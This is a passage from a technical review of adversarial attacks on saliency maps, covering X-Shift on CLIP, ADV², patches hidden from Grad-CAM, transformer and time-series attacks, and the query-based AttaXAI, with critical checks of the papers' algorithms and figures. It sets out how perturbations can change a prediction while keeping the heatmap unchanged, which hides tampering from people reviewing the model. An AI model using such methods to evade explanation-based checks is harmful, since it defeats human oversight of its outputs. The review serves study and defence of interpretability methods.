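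The printed algorithm has a second sign problem. It moves the pixels in the direction that increases the total loss, which would make the entropy term work as described but reverse the other three. No single direction makes all four terms do what Babadi and Karimipour intend. The mistakes may be only in the write-up, because for their comparison with ordinary attacks they describe using 400 steps of Adam rather than the algorithm's signed steps. Anyone reproducing the attack would have to work out which signs the experiments used.

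After each step, the algorithm keeps only the largest changes and restores the other pixel values. It sets no limit on the size of each change, although in the comparison with ordinary attacks no value could change by more than 4 levels out of 255.

X-Shift doesn't alter the model and is a white-box attack by the usual definition, though Babadi and Karimipour call it "grey-box" and write that it needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture. Their threat model gives the attacker gradients, which they justify by pointing out that CLIP's weights and architecture are public. The attacker has to run a backward pass through the image encoder to compute how a patch embedding depends on the pixels. That requires either the weights or a service that returns gradients, which few services would offer.

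### How far the maps moved

The main experiment used the validation images of ImageNet, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, and tested three versions of CLIP, named after the size of the network and the width of a patch in pixels. The table gives the intersection over union between the top patches before and after the attack. The figure in brackets is the approximate percentage of top patches that stayed in the top set, calculated from the reported overlap.

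| Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 (66%) | 0.450 (62%) | 0.551 (71%) |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 (76%) | 0.556 (71%) | 0.583 (74%) |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 (91%) | 0.867 (93%) | 0.727 (84%) |

On ImageNet, roughly a third of the top patches changed. On Flickr30k, the maps for two of the three networks barely changed, so the claim of "consistent degradation" across datasets is too strong. For comparison, if the top set is a quarter of all patches, two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.14.

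Because the overlap compares the attacked map only with the original, these numbers also can't establish where the importance went.

The evidence that the prediction stayed the same is weaker than it looks, because the main results give the largest change in any text's probability but not the percentage of images that kept their label. On ImageNet, the change was 0.004 for ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. A change this small doesn't guarantee that the label stayed the same, since ordinary attacks flipped CLIP's label with smaller ones. The whole-image embeddings for these two networks also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.81 with the originals, an angle of roughly 36 degrees. Babadi and Karimipour report that the label stayed the same in two individual cases, an airplane and a cat, both with "ground" as the target text.

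### Transfer between versions of CLIP

An attacker may not know which version of CLIP the victim uses, so Babadi and Karimipour made perturbations using each of the three networks and measured the overlap on all three. Lower overlap means more of the top patches changed.

| Perturbation made on | Map from ViT-B/16 | Map from ViT-B/32 | Map from ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.441 | 0.706 | 0.684 |
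| ViT-B/32 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.632 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.471 |

Perturbations made on ViT-B/32 transferred best, changing ViT-B/16's map nearly as much as ViT-B/32's own. Those made on ViT-L/14 had little effect on other models. On ViT-B/32, the attack left the order of the map's patches almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

The experiment lacks a control with random noise of the same size. Noise can reorder the top patches, as Ghorbani and colleagues found for gradient maps, so part of the apparent transfer might not come from the attack. Even where the overlap fell substantially, the second network's map may have moved away from its original state without moving towards the target text.

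Babadi and Karimipour report that the attack also shifted the maps produced by other heatmap methods, but they show this only in pictures. They add that these methods give diffuse, unreliable maps for CLIP even on unaltered images, which makes any shift hard to interpret.

### The ablation contradicts its description

Babadi and Karimipour ran the attack with some of the losses removed to find out which ones matter. This is the only experiment for which they report how similar the patches became to the target text.

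| Losses used | Overlap with original map | Similarity to target text | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.7857 | 0.2406 | 0.000066 |
| Map loss only | 0.8182 | 0.2405 | 0.000060 |
| Prediction and margin losses only | 0.7241 | 0.2364 | 0.000540 |

They conclude that the map loss causes the strongest movement and that the map hardly changes without it. Their overlap figures suggest the opposite, since lower overlap means more movement and the version without the map loss has the lowest overlap. They also say that removing the prediction loss made the probabilities change nine times as much, but the larger change occurred in the version that kept that loss.

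Similarity to the target text comes closer to measuring whether importance reached the chosen region. It rose from 0.2364 without the map loss to 0.2406 with all four losses, an increase of less than 2%. Babadi and Karimipour do not give the similarity for the unaltered image, so readers cannot calculate how much the whole attack raised it. The version without the map loss isn't a neutral baseline, because the margin loss also pulls patches towards the target text.

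The test was probably very small. The three overlaps are exactly what a single image would give if 44, 45 and 42 of its top 50 patches stayed in the top set. If so, the full attack and the map loss alone differ by one patch. A top set of 50 would also be impossible on the 7-by-7 grid that Babadi and Karimipour describe, which has only 49 patches. That grid fits ViT-B/32. On a 224-pixel image, 16-pixel patches give a 14-by-14 grid, and 14-pixel patches give a 16-by-16 grid.

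### Which text the map explains

A user who wants to know why CLIP chose "bench" would look at the map for "bench". Babadi and Karimipour's formal definition of overlap instead compares the maps for the target concept, "ground", before and after the attack. Their descriptions of the pictures suggest another comparison, between a map of the original image that highlights the object and a map of the attacked image that highlights patches matching the attacker's text.

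If the text changes together with the image, the map can move without any attack. Suppose a photograph has four patches, of which the first two contain a bench and the last two contain ground. The similarities might be:

| Text | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bench" | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| "ground" | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The map for "bench" is bright on the left and the map for "ground" is bright on the right. Both maps are correct and come from the same unaltered photograph. A figure would have to show the maps for both texts on both the original and the perturbed image to isolate the effect of the perturbation.

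If the text is "ground" throughout, the overlap is a poor measure of success for a different reason. The map loss strengthens the patches that already match "ground" best and weakens the others. In the example, it might raise patches 3 and 4 to 0.35 and 0.37 and lower the first two. That is the change the loss is designed to produce, but the same two patches would still rank highest, so the overlap would be 1. This may be why the map loss alone gave the highest overlap in the ablation.

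If the text is "bench" throughout, the losses affect the map only indirectly. The map loss does not include the similarity to "bench". The margin loss does, and its penalty is largest on the patches that show the bench, where the similarity to "bench" exceeds the similarity to "ground" by the most. Reducing that penalty can dim those patches in the "bench" map, but no term raises the similarity to "bench" on the patches that show ground. X-Shift as written is therefore closer to removing importance from the map that explains the prediction than to moving it to a chosen place.

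## Class activation maps, mask-based explanations and attacks that also change the prediction

A heatmap can help people notice that someone has tampered with an image. When an ordinary attack makes a network classify a bulldog as a soccer ball, the heatmap usually changes too. If it highlights an odd part of the photograph, the user has a reason to distrust the label. An attacker who controls both the prediction and the heatmap can remove that warning.

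In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018, published at USENIX Security in 2020), Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced ADV², an attack that changes the prediction and also makes the saliency map show what the attacker chooses. They tested it on the gradient map and on three kinds of map that do not come from passing scores back to the pixels: class activation maps, maps that a trained explainer network predicts, and maps found by optimising a mask.

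### One loss for the class and the map

The attacker chooses a class $c$ as well as a target map $h^t$. Writing $p_c$ for the probability that the network gives to class $c$, ADV² minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\log p_c(x+\delta) + \lambda\, \|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The first term pulls the output towards the chosen class, replacing the penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues put on any change in the output. The second is the same map term they used.

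The search takes signed steps and limits the change to each pixel value to $\varepsilon$, as the region attack by Ghorbani and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.031, about 8 brightness levels out of 255, for the ordinary label attack they used for comparison, and they list no separate limit for ADV². They often ran several hundred steps of the ordinary attack before adding the map term, which made the search much more efficient.

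ADV² is a white-box attack on both the classifier and the explainer, so the attacker needs the weights of both. The basic procedure also needs different additions for the four kinds of map.

For the gradient map, ReLU's zero second derivative stalls the search, as it did for Dombrowski and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues leave the network alone and replace only the slope of ReLU in the backward pass, using

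$$s(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & \text{if } z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & \text{if } z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

with a small $\tau$ such as 0.0001. The derivative of $s$ is positive on both sides of zero and falls off slowly. At $z = 0.5$ it is about 0.0008, while the corresponding value for softplus with $\beta = 100$ is about $2 \times 10^{-20}$, so units far from switching still give the search some signal. As printed, however, $s$ is not smooth. It rises to 1 just below zero, drops to 0 at zero and then rises to 1 again.

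Zhang and colleagues report that $s$ worked much better than the sigmoid function. The sigmoid is the derivative of softplus with $\beta = 1$, which approximates ReLU very loosely. The comparison therefore doesn't show that $s$ would work better than softplus with the $\beta$ of 10 to 100 that Dombrowski and colleagues used.

### Class activation maps

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces a set of channels, each a small grid of activations. The network averages each channel over the grid, and a single linear layer turns the averages into logits. If $a_k[i,j]$ is the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$ and $w_{k,c}$ is the weight from that channel to class $c$, the map is

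$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j]$$

The scores at all positions, plus a constant, add up to the logit or a fixed multiple of it. A bright cell therefore means the activations there contributed a lot to the class.

An attacker can manipulate a class activation map (CAM) with ordinary gradient descent, because activations change continuously with the pixels. The target is also much easier to match. ResNet-50 shrinks a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid before the final average, so the attacker has to match 49 values instead of 50,176. However, an enlarged 7-by-7 grid can't show fine detail, so the attacker can't make the map display a legible sentence.

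The averaging step also separates the map from the prediction. Suppose the grid has two cells, left and right, and there are two channels. Channel 1 has activations $(4, 0)$ and counts only towards "dog", and channel 2 has activations $(0, 1)$ and counts only towards "truck". Ignoring the constant factor from averaging, the logits are 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", and the map for "dog" is $(4, 0)$.

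If channel 1 changes to $(0, 4)$, the map moves entirely to the right, but both logits stay the same because the average ignores position. If channel 2 changes to $(5, 0)$ instead, "truck" has the highest logit, 5, and its map is $(5, 0)$, which looks just like the original map for "dog". The formula allows both changes, but experiments are needed to show whether a barely visible perturbation can produce them.

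*Grad-CAM* (2016) extended CAM to many more convolutional networks. It replaces the linear layer's weights with the gradient of the class's output with respect to each channel, averaged over the grid. It then sets negative scores in the map to zero. If the output is the logit and the network ends in an average and a linear layer, these weights are proportional to CAM's, so the two maps differ only in scale and in the negative scores that Grad-CAM removes.

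Zhang and colleagues attacked Grad-CAM with the procedure they used for CAM. In a ReLU network, the gradient-based weights hardly respond to the pixels, but the activations respond enough for the attack to work. Every attack reached the chosen class, and the maps differed from those of the unaltered images by an average of 0.07 per pixel, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack that targeted only the label. This is direct evidence that Grad-CAM is vulnerable, which the papers behind Sarpong and Commey's broader claim did not provide.

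### Maps from a trained explainer

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network to draw the map. Their method is usually called RTS. A good map, on their definition, marks a small region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the class and whose removal prevents it from doing so. For a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, the training loss is

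$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(M) - \log p_c(\Phi(x, M)) + \lambda_3\, p_c(\Phi(x, 1-M))^{\lambda_4}$$

Here $\Phi(x, M)$ keeps the pixels where the mask is 1 and replaces those where it is 0 with a blurred copy or a noisy random colour. TV penalises abrupt changes in the mask, and AV penalises its average size. The third term rewards a mask whose contents the classifier recognises, and the last term penalises a mask that leaves evidence outside it. Once trained, the explainer needs no access to the classifier and can process more than a hundred images per second.

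The explainer's encoder is a copy of ResNet-50 with fixed weights, and further layers turn the encoder's features into a mask. The explainer also receives the class to explain. In 30% of the training cases, Dabkowski and Gal supplied a wrong class and penalised only the mask's size, so the explainer learned to return an empty mask for a class that is not in the image.

The attacker therefore has to mislead two networks with one perturbation. Suppose the classifier now labels a dog as a truck. A filter behind the encoder dims every position whose features do not match "truck", so the map may come out nearly empty unless the perturbation also changes the encoder's features. Zhang and colleagues found that the basic loss often failed here, so they added a term for the difference between the encoder's output for the attacked image and its output for the chosen class. They do not define exactly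 what the encoder's output for a class is. They attribute the failure only to the encoder's large role in producing the map, which the filter plausibly explains.

### Maps found by optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a new mask for each image. Zhang and colleagues call this method MASK. In its basic form it solves

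$$\min_m\ \lambda\, \|1 - m\|_1 + p_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

A value of 1 keeps a pixel and a value of 0 deletes it, usually by blurring. The search looks for the smallest deletion that makes the class's probability collapse. (Zhang and colleagues describe the values the other way round, but with their formula that would make deleting the whole image the best solution.)

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that such a mask can act as an attack on the classifier, for example by drawing faint swirls along the rim of a cup instead of hiding the object. To discourage this, they optimised a coarse mask (28 by 28 for the GoogLeNet network), penalised jagged edges and shifted the image slightly at random. Each map took 300 optimisation steps.

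This is the hardest kind of map to attack, because no single formula gives the map as a function of the pixels. The map is the result of a search, and every change to the image changes the search. ADV² therefore becomes an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(x', m^*(x')) \quad \text{where} \quad m^*(x') = \arg\min_m\ \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x')$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked image and $\ell_{\text{map}}$ is the loss that MASK minimises. Running the full search for a mask after every change to the image would take far too long, so Zhang and colleagues alternate between updating the mask and updating the image.

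Simple alternation would fail. While the mask is held fixed, its distance from the target doesn't depend on the image at all, so the map term has a derivative of zero. ADV² instead evaluates the loss at the mask as it would be after one more step of the inner search:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(x',\ m - \xi\, \nabla_m \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x')\big)$$

That next mask does depend on the image. Suppose, for example, that the image $x'$ and the mask $m$ are single numbers that both start at 0, that the inner loss is $\frac{1}{2}(m - x')^2$, and that the attacker wants a mask of 1. If the mask is held fixed, the derivative of $(m-1)^2$ with respect to $x'$ is 0. With a look-ahead of size $\xi = 0.1$, the next mask is $0.1x'$, and the derivative of $(0.1x' - 1)^2$ at 0 is −0.2, so the attacker should raise $x'$. Solving the inner problem exactly would give a derivative of −2, which is ten times as large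 but has the same sign.

In practice, the attack took several inner steps instead of one. Every 50 iterations it also replaced the running mask with a new one, because it could drift away from the map a user would see. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical justification that assumes a smooth inner loss, and they acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to these networks.

### Changing the class while keeping the map

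The main tests used two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, each with 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. The target class was chosen at random, and the target map was the one for the unaltered photograph. The experiments therefore tested whether the attacker could change the label while leaving the explanation looking unchanged.

The table gives the share of attacks that reached the chosen class, followed by the average difference per pixel between the attacked image's map and the benign map. The first figure in each cell is for ResNet-50 and the second for DenseNet-169.

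| Map | Chosen class reached | Difference, ordinary attack | Difference, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% / 100% | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

The success rates of 96% to 100% measure only the label, regardless of what the map looked like. To assess the maps, Zhang and colleagues measured the intersection over union of the highlighted areas. It averaged above 0.5, their threshold for a plausible map, for all four methods. On ResNet-50 it was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 under the ordinary attack. The threshold is fairly low, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share two-thirds of their pixels.

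They repeated the test on a skin-lesion classifier that distinguishes seven conditions and came second in a 2018 competition. The attack changed the diagnosis, while the overlap between the attacked and benign maps stayed above 0.62 for every method. A dermatologist who checked the heatmap would have seen little wrong, although no dermatologist took part in the study.

Another version of ADV² shifts pixels by small distances, bending the image slightly, instead of changing their brightness directly. The maps again stayed much closer to the benign ones than under an ordinary attack of the same type, though MASK was somewhat more resistant than the other explanation methods.

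### Random classes with random maps

Preserving an image's original map is easier than producing a map the attacker chooses, because the search starts from an image that already has the target map. Two further experiments come closer to letting the attacker choose any map. In the first, Zhang and colleagues picked a random class and a random target map, which was a filled rectangle or circle at a random position, with a score of 1 inside and 0 outside. On ResNet-50, 99% to 100% of the attacks made the model predict the chosen class.

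They report the final map's distance from the target and from the benign map, but not the starting distance between the target and the benign map. That starting distance must lie between the difference and the sum of the two reported distances. The last column gives how much of it the attack removed, calculated from these limits.

| Map | Distance from target | Distance from benign map | Starting distance removed |
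|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 | 91–93% |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 | 83–88% |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 | 44–74% |
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 | 62% at most, possibly none |

For CAM and RTS, the attacker clearly controlled the map. For MASK, the attack moved the map roughly half to three-quarters of the way to the target. The figures for gradient maps are consistent with no movement toward the target on average, although the published examples resemble their targets. Gradient maps are naturally grainy, which makes a solid shape hard to match, so this result doesn't conflict with the close matches that Dombrowski and colleagues achieved when their targets were maps of real photographs.

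In the second experiment, the target was the benign map of another photograph, from a different class than the one the attacker chose for the prediction. For example, an attack could make the model classify a photograph of a dog as a truck while producing the map of a photograph of a teapot. All the attacks on ResNet-50 reached the chosen class, with an average confidence of at least 0.99. Zhang and colleagues describe the maps as highly similar to their targets, based on measures of both distance and overlap. This experiment is the nearest equivalent to the main one by Dombrowski and colleagues, except that it changes the predicted class instead of keeping the output constant.

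### The gap between prediction and explanation

Zhang and colleagues infer from these experiments that a classifier and its explainer are only partly aligned. If a map fully described how the network reached its prediction, an attacker could not choose the map and the prediction separately. They suggest that each method captures one aspect of the network's behaviour. The gradient measures local sensitivity, CAM uses the late activations, and MASK measures the effect of deleting pixels. RTS depends on an encoder that may not behave like the classifier. An attacker therefore has to manipulate only the aspect that the user's method captures.

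The inference is convincing for CAM and RTS, where the random-map results are strong and the mechanism is easy to see, but it is weaker for the gradient. As with attacks that don't change the prediction, the map may still accurately show the one thing it measures.

The gradient map overlapped least with the benign map in the main tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack uses the gradient to change the class, so it cannot easily leave the gradient intact. To support this, they prove that, for integrated gradients, a class's probability can change by no more than the total absolute change in the pixel scores. Their proof uses the original photograph as the baseline, but the same bound holds for any fixed baseline because the scores always add up to the difference in output.

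The bound barely constrains an attacker, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be loose. Raising a class's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 requires the scores for that class to change by at least 0.8 in total, which is about 0.000005 for each of the 150,528 pixel values. The user would also normally see a map for "dog" before the attack and a map for "truck" after it, and if both predictions are equally confident, their scores can have nearly the same total.

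### Weak transfer between explainers

If each method measures something different, an attack built for one should often fail on another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing all four maps for images attacked on ResNet-50. Each row of the table is a map a user might compute, and each column is an attack. The numbers are average differences from the benign map, so a low number means the tampering stayed hidden.

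| Map the user computes | Ordinary label attack | Built for gradient | Built for CAM | Built for MASK | Built for RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Most attacks were little better hidden from a second explanation method than the ordinary attack was, and those built for MASK were far more conspicuous on RTS. But attacks built for CAM partly transferred, reducing the difference by 36% on MASK and 41% on RTS compared with the ordinary attack. This may be partly because CAM and RTS both rely on the late features of a convolutional network.

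The experiment again tested attacks that preserve the benign map. The results don't show whether a new map of the attacker's choosing would appear under a second method, which is a harder question.

### Patches that hide from Grad-CAM

When a perturbation covers the whole image, nobody can be certain which region a correct map should highlight. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash avoided this problem by changing only a visible square in one corner, which covers 8.2% of the image and whose pixels can take any value. They argue that the cause of the wrong prediction must therefore lie inside the square, so a reliable map should highlight it.

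Grad-CAM highlights an ordinary adversarial patch. To reduce this, Subramanya and colleagues added a second term to the patch's loss, which measures the share of the heatmap's total importance that falls on the patch. The attacker chooses the predicted class and moves importance off the patch, but does not choose where it goes.

| Network | Chosen class reached, ordinary / hidden patch | Importance on the patch, ordinary / hidden patch |
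|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98% / 77.88% | 76.26% / 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% / 90.3% | 61.9% / 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% / 93.6% | 71.3% / 5.3% |

A uniform heatmap would put 8.2% of its importance on the patch, so the hidden patches were no brighter than average. Fewer attacks reached the chosen class when they also had to hide the patch, especially on VGG-19. One weakness in the argument about the cause is that each cell in a late convolutional layer responds to a large part of the image, so a patch can create activations well outside its own borders. Grad-CAM may therefore correctly show where the decisive activations are, while a user reads the map as showing which pixels caused them.

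One test came closer to controlling what the heatmap showed. A dark patch in the heatmap might arouse suspicion, so the researchers designed the patch to increase the importance shown in the opposite top corner. That corner's share of the total importance rose from 1.65% with an ordinary patch to 7.57%, still slightly below what a flat map would give a square of that size. The heatmap became more even, but no bright spot appeared in the chosen corner.

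The patches also stayed partly hidden from a different method, which slides a small black box over the image and records how much the class's score drops. The patch's share fell from 80.44% to 31.59%, but the patch was still nearly four times as bright as average.

Subramanya and colleagues also tried barely visible perturbations, which changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The map became less similar to the original than under an ordinary attack, but they did not aim for a particular map. As described, the map term could not have helped, because they extended the region to the whole image, and the share of importance inside the whole image is always 1.

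### Vision transformers and time series

*Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026) presents A-SAGE, an attack on vision transformers that pushes the prediction away from the correct class without targeting a specific new one. One further loss term spreads out the network's attention. Another lowers the relevance that a form of LRP adapted to transformers assigns to the patches that originally mattered most, and raises the relevance it assigns to all the others.

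The attack does not target a specific map. Across the networks the researchers attacked directly, the cosine similarity between the original and attacked maps clustered around zero. The maps therefore changed, but this measure does not show what they changed into. The paper makes the stronger claim that the new maps are coherent false justifications for the wrong label. In its main example, a network misclassifies an espresso as eggnog and its heatmap shifts to the white froth.

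Such examples are suggestive, but nothing in the loss connects the map to the new label. According to the printed algorithm, the attack computes relevance for the original class throughout, whereas a user would want to know why the network chose "eggnog". Images attacked on one transformer, CaiT-S, also fooled another, ViT-B, 79.4% of the time and the convolutional network ResNet-50 49.7% of the time, but these rates cover only the labels and do not measure whether the misleading map transferred.

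The same kind of attack also works on time series. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers of heartbeats, brain activity and other signals. Explanations for these classifiers mark the important moments in the signal. Their white-box method, TSEF, first finds short stretches of the signal that affect both the prediction and the explanation, then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within them. It aims to change the prediction to a random new class and make the explanation match a reference explanation.

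That reference is either the known evidence for the original class or the most important tenth of the explanation before the attack. TSEF therefore changes the prediction to a chosen class but mostly preserves an explanation instead of imposing a new one. On one synthetic dataset, it reached the chosen class in 85% of cases and scored 0.845 for agreement with the reference, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary attack reached the class equally often but scored 0.258, and a version of ADV² adapted to time series reached it in 80% of cases and scored 0.617. Random noise almost never changed the class but scored 0.786, so much of TSEF's agreement existed before the attack.

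On heartbeats, the advantage over ADV² nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.713 and 0.705. Wang and colleagues argue that small changes spread over a whole signal tend to scatter importance outside the reference region, and they prove a version of this for a single step of an ordinary label attack. The proof doesn't cover attacks that also control the explanation, and the heartbeat results suggest that spreading the changes doesn't always weaken an attack much.

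## Attacks without access to gradients

Most of the attacks so far compute gradients through the network, so the attacker needs its weights, which companies and hospitals often keep private. An attacker without the weights can either submit images to the victim's system and learn from what it returns, or prepare the perturbation on a different network and hope that it also works on the victim's.

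### Four levels of access

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) ranks attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box attackers, who know the most, to "no-box" attackers, who cannot query the network at all. Between them, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and typically trains a generative model to produce attacked images, while a black-box attacker sees only the network's output for a limited number of queries.

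This ranking comes from attacks on predictions, so it leaves out whether the system also returns a saliency map. That matters a great deal for attacks on maps, so a ranking with four levels is more useful for them.

An attacker with access to the model's weights and gradients can run any of the white-box attacks. Some attackers get this access without breaking into anything, because the victim uses a public network such as VGG-16 unchanged, and anyone can download its weights.

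**When queries return the output and the map**, the attacker can test any image and see how far its map is from the target. AttaXAI, the attack by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, uses this level of access.

If queries return only the model's output, the attacker has to work out the saliency map from it. For a gradient map, the attacker can in principle do this by raising each pixel value slightly, one at a time, and measuring how much the output changes. For VGG-16 that takes about 150,000 queries per map, so a search that needs 50,000 maps would take about 7.5 billion queries. A service that rounds its probabilities would also hide most of these changes. For LRP, even unlimited queries may not be enough, because two networks with identical outputs can have opposite LRP maps.

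An attacker who cannot query the model has to build the perturbation on a substitute network. The evidence that a chosen map carries over to the attacked model is weak. Attacks usually transfer weakly between explainers, and the tests on different versions of CLIP did not measure whether importance reached the target. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues leave transfer to future work.

Some attacks that target both the prediction and the map combine these levels. *Target specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2022) adapts AdvEdge, an earlier attack on classifiers and their explainers, to work without gradients. The adapted attack combines perturbations transferred from other networks with a genetic algorithm that uses the victim's output scores. *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* presents an attack for the "decision-based" setting,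 where the attacker sees the predicted label but no probabilities. Like ADV², and unlike attacks that hold the output constant, it makes the network predict a class the attacker picked.

### Who would show an outsider the map

Researchers often describe black-box access as the realistic threat. Baia (2023) argues in *Black Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language* that this is so for a model that explains its predictions in text, because the attacker needs no model-specific information. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also call it realistic to assume that every query returns a map, because real applications already include explanations. They cite three reviews in support, mostly about medicine.

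But a hospital can use heatmaps without letting outsiders request them. A radiologist may see a map for each scan, while a patient sees at most the result. To run AttaXAI, an attacker would need to submit tens of thousands of altered scans and save every map. An employee or a customer with a copy of the software might be able to do this, and so might a customer of an online service that sells explanations with its predictions.

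Public demonstration websites return maps to anyone. On one, visitors can draw a digit or supply a photograph and see its LRP heatmap. But nobody makes an important decision from these maps, so an attacker would gain little by manipulating them.

There appears to be no documented case of such an attack outside research, with or without gradients. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful attack leaves the prediction unchanged and the victim may never suspect the map.

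### How AttaXAI searches

In *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) used queries to attack explanations for security systems, working with tabular data. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues believe their later attack was the first black-box attack on gradient-based maps of images.

AttaXAI uses an evolution strategy, a search that tries random variations and moves towards the ones that score best. Its goal and loss are nearly the same as in the white-box attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, and the main difference is how it finds the direction to move in.

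1. Submit the target photograph and save its map as the target $h^t$. Submit the original image $x$ and save its output $g(x)$.
2. Draw $n$ random images $z_1, \dots, z_n$ around the current image $\hat{x}$, by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
3. Submit each of them, and receive its output and its map for the original label.
4. Give each a score $\mathcal{L}(z_k)$, the weighted sum of its map error and its output error, where lower is better.

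5. Estimate the gradient of the average score from the samples:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\,\frac{z_k - \hat{x}}{\sigma^2}$$

6. Move $\hat{x}$ a small distance against this estimate, and adjust $\sigma$ in a similar way.
7. Reduce the learning rate by 0.1% and return to step 2, until the queries run out.

Step 5 weights each sample's noise by its score, so noise that led to a bad score dominates the sum. Moving the image against the sum therefore takes it away from that noise.

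Step 6 of the printed algorithm adds the estimate instead of subtracting it, which would make the score worse. The errors fell during the experiments, so the program presumably subtracted it.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues are also inconsistent about which output the attack needs. The abstract and the algorithm refer to logits, but most of the text refers to probabilities. An outsider is more likely to get probabilities, and many systems would return only the few most likely classes.

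### Why it needs no softplus copy

The white-box attack stalls on an ordinary ReLU network because the gradient map is constant within each linear region. AttaXAI avoids this problem because its samples can fall in more than one region.

The two-pixel model $g(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ from earlier illustrates this. The image is $(0.50,\ 0.49)$, its map is $(1, 0)$, and the attacker wants $(0, 1)$. Suppose $\sigma = 0.01$ and the attacker draws two samples with opposite noise.

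| Noise | Image submitted | Map returned | Squared map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.01, +0.01) | (0.49, 0.50) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (+0.01, −0.01) | (0.51, 0.48) | (1, 0) | 2 |

Leaving out the output term, which is tiny here, the estimate is

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{2}\left[0 + 2 \times \frac{(0.01,\ -0.01)}{0.0001}\right] = (100,\ -100)$$

A step with learning rate 0.0001 moves the image to $(0.49,\ 0.50)$, where the map is $(0, 1)$ and the output is still 0.50.

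Averaging over random noise smooths the kink in ReLU, much as softplus does, and $\sigma$ sets how far from the kink the search still gets a signal. The attacker also uses the victim's real network throughout, so there is no risk that the image works on a softplus copy but fails on the original.

Attacks without access to gradients need many queries. In a two-pixel image, a random change has a good chance of pointing roughly the right way, but in an image with 150,528 values, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the best one is typically about 0.0026. Combining 100 samples raises it to about 0.026 at best, so most of each step still goes in directions that don't help the attack.

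### The experiments

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues used four trained models: VGG-16 and Inception-v3 for ImageNet, and VGG-16 and MobileNet for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They attacked gradient maps, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. For each combination of model and method, they drew 100 random pairs of images, used the map of one image as the target for the other, and allowed 50,000 queries per attack. They also tried eight configurations that varied the learning rate, the number of samples per step and the sampling method.

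Every attacked image kept its label. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues describe the attacked images in their figures as virtually identical to the originals, and the maps as essentially identical to the targets. The average errors are less flattering. These are the ones for VGG-16 on ImageNet:

| Queries | Map error | Image error | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.010 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
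| 20,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.017 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30,000 | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.022 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.027 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50,000 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.033 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

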